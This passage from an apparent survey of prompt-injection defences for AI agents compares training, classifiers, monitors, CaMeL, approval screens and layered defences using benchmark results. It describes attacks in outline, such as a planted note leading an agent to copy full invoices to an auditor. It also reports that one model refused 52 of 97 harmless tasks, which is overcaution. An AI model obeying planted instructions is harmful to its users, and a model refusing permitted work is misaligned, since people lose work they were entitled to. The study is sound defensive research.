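| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

(The rows don't add up to 100%, because a model can translate a question and also answer it, or do something else entirely.)

ISE and ASIDE give the model a stronger signal of where text comes from. Models using these methods answered far fewer planted questions. This supports the view that many injections succeed because models separate instructions from content poorly, although the training that comes with these methods may explain part of the effect.

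Every defence also made the model leave out more text that it should have kept. If researchers measure only attack success, a translation with a missing sentence counts as a success for the defence. Models also left out text when using tools. In 252 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never carried out the planted instruction, but they dropped the planted text in 27–47% of cases where the task required it as data. Better training can reduce these omissions. After Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to prefer handling text over dropping it, the share it left out in editing tasks fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it followed no more planted questions than before.

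### Screening what the agent reads

A separate classifier can check each tool result and block or clean anything that looks like an attack. If it works, the agent never reads the planted instruction and so doesn't have to refuse it. Anthropic's injection detectors stopped most of the newer coding attacks that had worked on Fable 5.1.

How suspicious a classifier should be depends on what its mistakes cost. Hermon and colleagues express this as a threshold. If a passage has probability α of being an attack, dropping it is the better choice when

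α > *C*<sub>fid</sub> / (*C*<sub>fid</sub> + *C*<sub>sec</sub>),

where *C*<sub>fid</sub> is the cost of losing legitimate text and *C*<sub>sec</sub> the cost of a successful attack. If an attack on a payment agent costs 99 times as much as a lost sentence, the agent should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translation service with the opposite costs, the threshold is 99%. No single setting can be right for both.

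Classifiers also make mistakes that changing the threshold can't fix. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that trained defences and external classifiers rely on shortcuts, such as a passage's position, topic or use of certain words, and so reject harmless text with the same features. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that current models mostly recognise familiar attacks.

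A classifier that looks for tricks may also miss a harmful request in plain words. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested one such classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, on harmful requests that users made to agents. A simple safety instruction in the system prompt worked better, reducing performance by 37.3% on average on harmful tasks and by 5.8% on harmless ones. Unlike the classifier, such an instruction makes the agent more likely to refuse, but the study did not test it on requests planted in content the agent reads.

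Some systems check the agent's output instead of its input. In Guo and colleagues' test with human attackers, a monitor that looked for broken rules reduced the attackers' success rate against the trained model from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks. Kariyappa and Suh had models check for conflicts or review their own drafts. With GPT-5.3, their best monitor prevented 86% of rule violations under fixed attacks but only 45% under adaptive ones. These monitors can stop a harmful act even after the model has accepted the instruction, if the check comes before the act.

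### Keeping untrusted content away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task.
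2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the task requires reading untrusted content, a quarantined model reads it and returns a value, such as a date or a summary. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and can use these labels to block a tool call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a named colleague. Instructions planted in the notes can distort the summary, but they can't add a second recipient, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the notes. If the colleague's address is in the notes, the attacker may be able to change it, and then only the labels can stop the message.

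In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents divide up the work. They switched off the rules that use the labels, so any improvement came from keeping untrusted content away from the planning model. The table gives results with and without CaMeL in each agent.

| Model | Attack success, without | Attack success, with | Harmless tasks completed, without | Harmless tasks completed, with |
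|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |

Almost no attacks succeeded when the planning model couldn't read the planted text, which is some of the best causal evidence on how diversions work. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, whose planning model then read it as a trusted request. Triedman and colleagues' attacks passed between agents in a similar way. After Peters-Gill and colleagues added a separate channel for untrusted data, no attack succeeded, but GPT-4.1 completed only 24.7% of its harmless tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 66.0%.

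CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by 13 percentage points with no measured benefit, because the model already resisted every attack in this test. CaMeL could help it only against attacks stronger than the benchmark's. Fable 5's figures look low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have refused them because it associated the test environment with attacks. Of the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

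Most of the lost tasks failed because the program has to be complete before anyone knows what the tools will return, whereas an ordinary agent can change course as it learns more. Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens. Their programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. They kept at most 57% of leading models' usual performance. An attacker could still disguise part of a page to make the agent take the wrong branch of a legitimate program.

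CaMeL is also slower than simple marking or filtering, according to *ToolFence* (2026). *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that CaMeL has no mathematical proof of soundness and that its labels miss some ways untrusted data can influence a result.

CaMeL does little to stop planted text from bypassing a model's refusals, because the quarantined model still reads that text and writes output. For example, keeping the planning model away from the planted text won't stop an attacker from getting abusive language into a summary that the user has asked the agent to send. The quarantined model would have to refuse, or something would have to check its output. The experiments measured hijacked actions and didn't test this case.

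### Asking the user first

Many agents ask for permission before they send, buy or delete something. Asking limits the damage if the user notices something is wrong, but it doesn't change how the model reads planted text or whether the model refuses.

Users often don't notice when an agent asks to do something it shouldn't. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted note leads it to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable.

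Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe, with four kinds of approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's rules and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
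| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They knew their task was to review requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. People who see an unsafe request once a month would probably pay less attention.

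Frequent questions make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of questions in a session. One remedy is to let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask only when it needs to leave. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this cut questions in Claude Code by 84%. The protection then depends on the sandbox's settings.

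### Does one kind of training help with the other?

A model that mistakes planted text for an instruction can still refuse it, so safety training for chat should help. How much of this training carries over to tool use depends on the model. In Nawal and colleagues' small trial of plain-text refusal training, the share of harmful user requests that led to a tool call fell by 19.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 61.5 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but runs on some other models were inconclusive. Models might not refuse planted requests as reliably as they refuse requests from users.

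*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) proposes SafeKeep, a system for restoring refusals that tools have weakened. SafeKeep first has the model judge the user's request with the tool descriptions rewritten as ordinary text. It then either lets the agent proceed or starts a refusal for the model to complete. This makes refusal more likely when the user is the attacker. In an embedded attack, the user's request is innocent, so SafeKeep would also have to judge every instruction the agent encounters during the task.

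Training against injection can also help with direct misuse. If the operator puts safety rules in the system message, a user's harmful request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. In Guo and colleagues' tests with such rules in place, training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% and left the model about as helpful. They deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training because a simple program can't grade them reliably, so the improvement carried over from training on other kinds of conflict.

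That result depends on the operator writing down the rules. The two kinds of resistance also did not improve together in Claude Opus 5.5. None of these trials compared how often an agent carries out a harmful request and a harmless one planted in the same document with the same wording around them. That comparison could measure how much refusals add to an agent's protection against planted text.

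### Defences in combination

The DefenseComposer study by Chen and colleagues tested 13 defences alone and in combination, 65 arrangements in all. For each arrangement, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash did 40 AgentDojo tasks without an attack and 240 runs under attack. The researchers then wrote new attacks for three of the combinations and tested each combination in 100 runs under attack.

| Defences | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded |
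|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% | 14–44% |
| Boundary marks and a limit on tools | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Check on actions and cleaning of tool results | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Spotlighting, two cleaners and a check on actions | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

(The range in the top right cell covers the three sets of tailored attacks, each run on the undefended agent.)

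The combination of four defences completed only 2 of 40 tasks, though it looks perfect on attack success alone. The lighter pair kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness, and the tailored attacks worked equally often against both combinations. The pair completed 75.0% of tasks under attack, but this probably overstates its performance, since the figure fell to 64.6% in a larger test on other tasks. CaMeL, which Chen and colleagues ran for comparison, completed 30.0% of the tasks without an attack and used almost five times as much text as the undefended agent.

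Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the four-part combination's 38 failed tasks to defences interfering with one another. In a test of a simpler combination, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. Spotlighting made the title long enough for a cleaner to inspect, the cleaner removed "Help" as a suspected instruction, and the agent wrote "me". When the researchers kept more information about where cleaned text had come from, the four-part combination completed 35.0% of its tasks and still blocked every fixed attack. This was a large improvement, but less than half the undefended agent's completion rate.

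### More layers or fewer powers

In a layered defence, each layer can catch attacks that the others miss. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only 0.1% get through. OWASP, a software security foundation, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommend layered defences for systems built on language models.

In practice, though, layers are rarely independent. A passage that looks like ordinary business to one model often looks that way to another, and in the DefenseComposer tests four layers did no better than two against tailored attacks. Guo and colleagues found that adding simple defences around their trained model helped little against fixed attacks and sometimes made it less robust and less capable, but their output monitor helped against human attackers. An extra layer therefore seems most useful when it checks something different from the others, such as the finished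 action instead of the incoming text, and when someone has tested the whole combination on ordinary work.

Others prefer to restrict what agents can do. An agent that can't send money can't be tricked into sending it to a thief, however persuasive the planted text. Restrictions like this work even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, which a classifier isn't guaranteed to catch. CaMeL's results suggest that restrictions reduce usefulness less for stronger models.

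But people often want an agent to act on what it reads. A worker may ask it to do whatever the manager's latest email says, and the untrusted email then has to determine what the agent does. Restrictions also work poorly against some embedded jailbreaks. An agent can send a threat or a fraudulent offer using only the mailbox its user gave it for answering email. Taking the mailbox away would stop the attack, but it would also prevent most of the agent's work. If the agent keeps the mailbox, either the model has to refuse to write the message or someone has to read the draft before it goes out.
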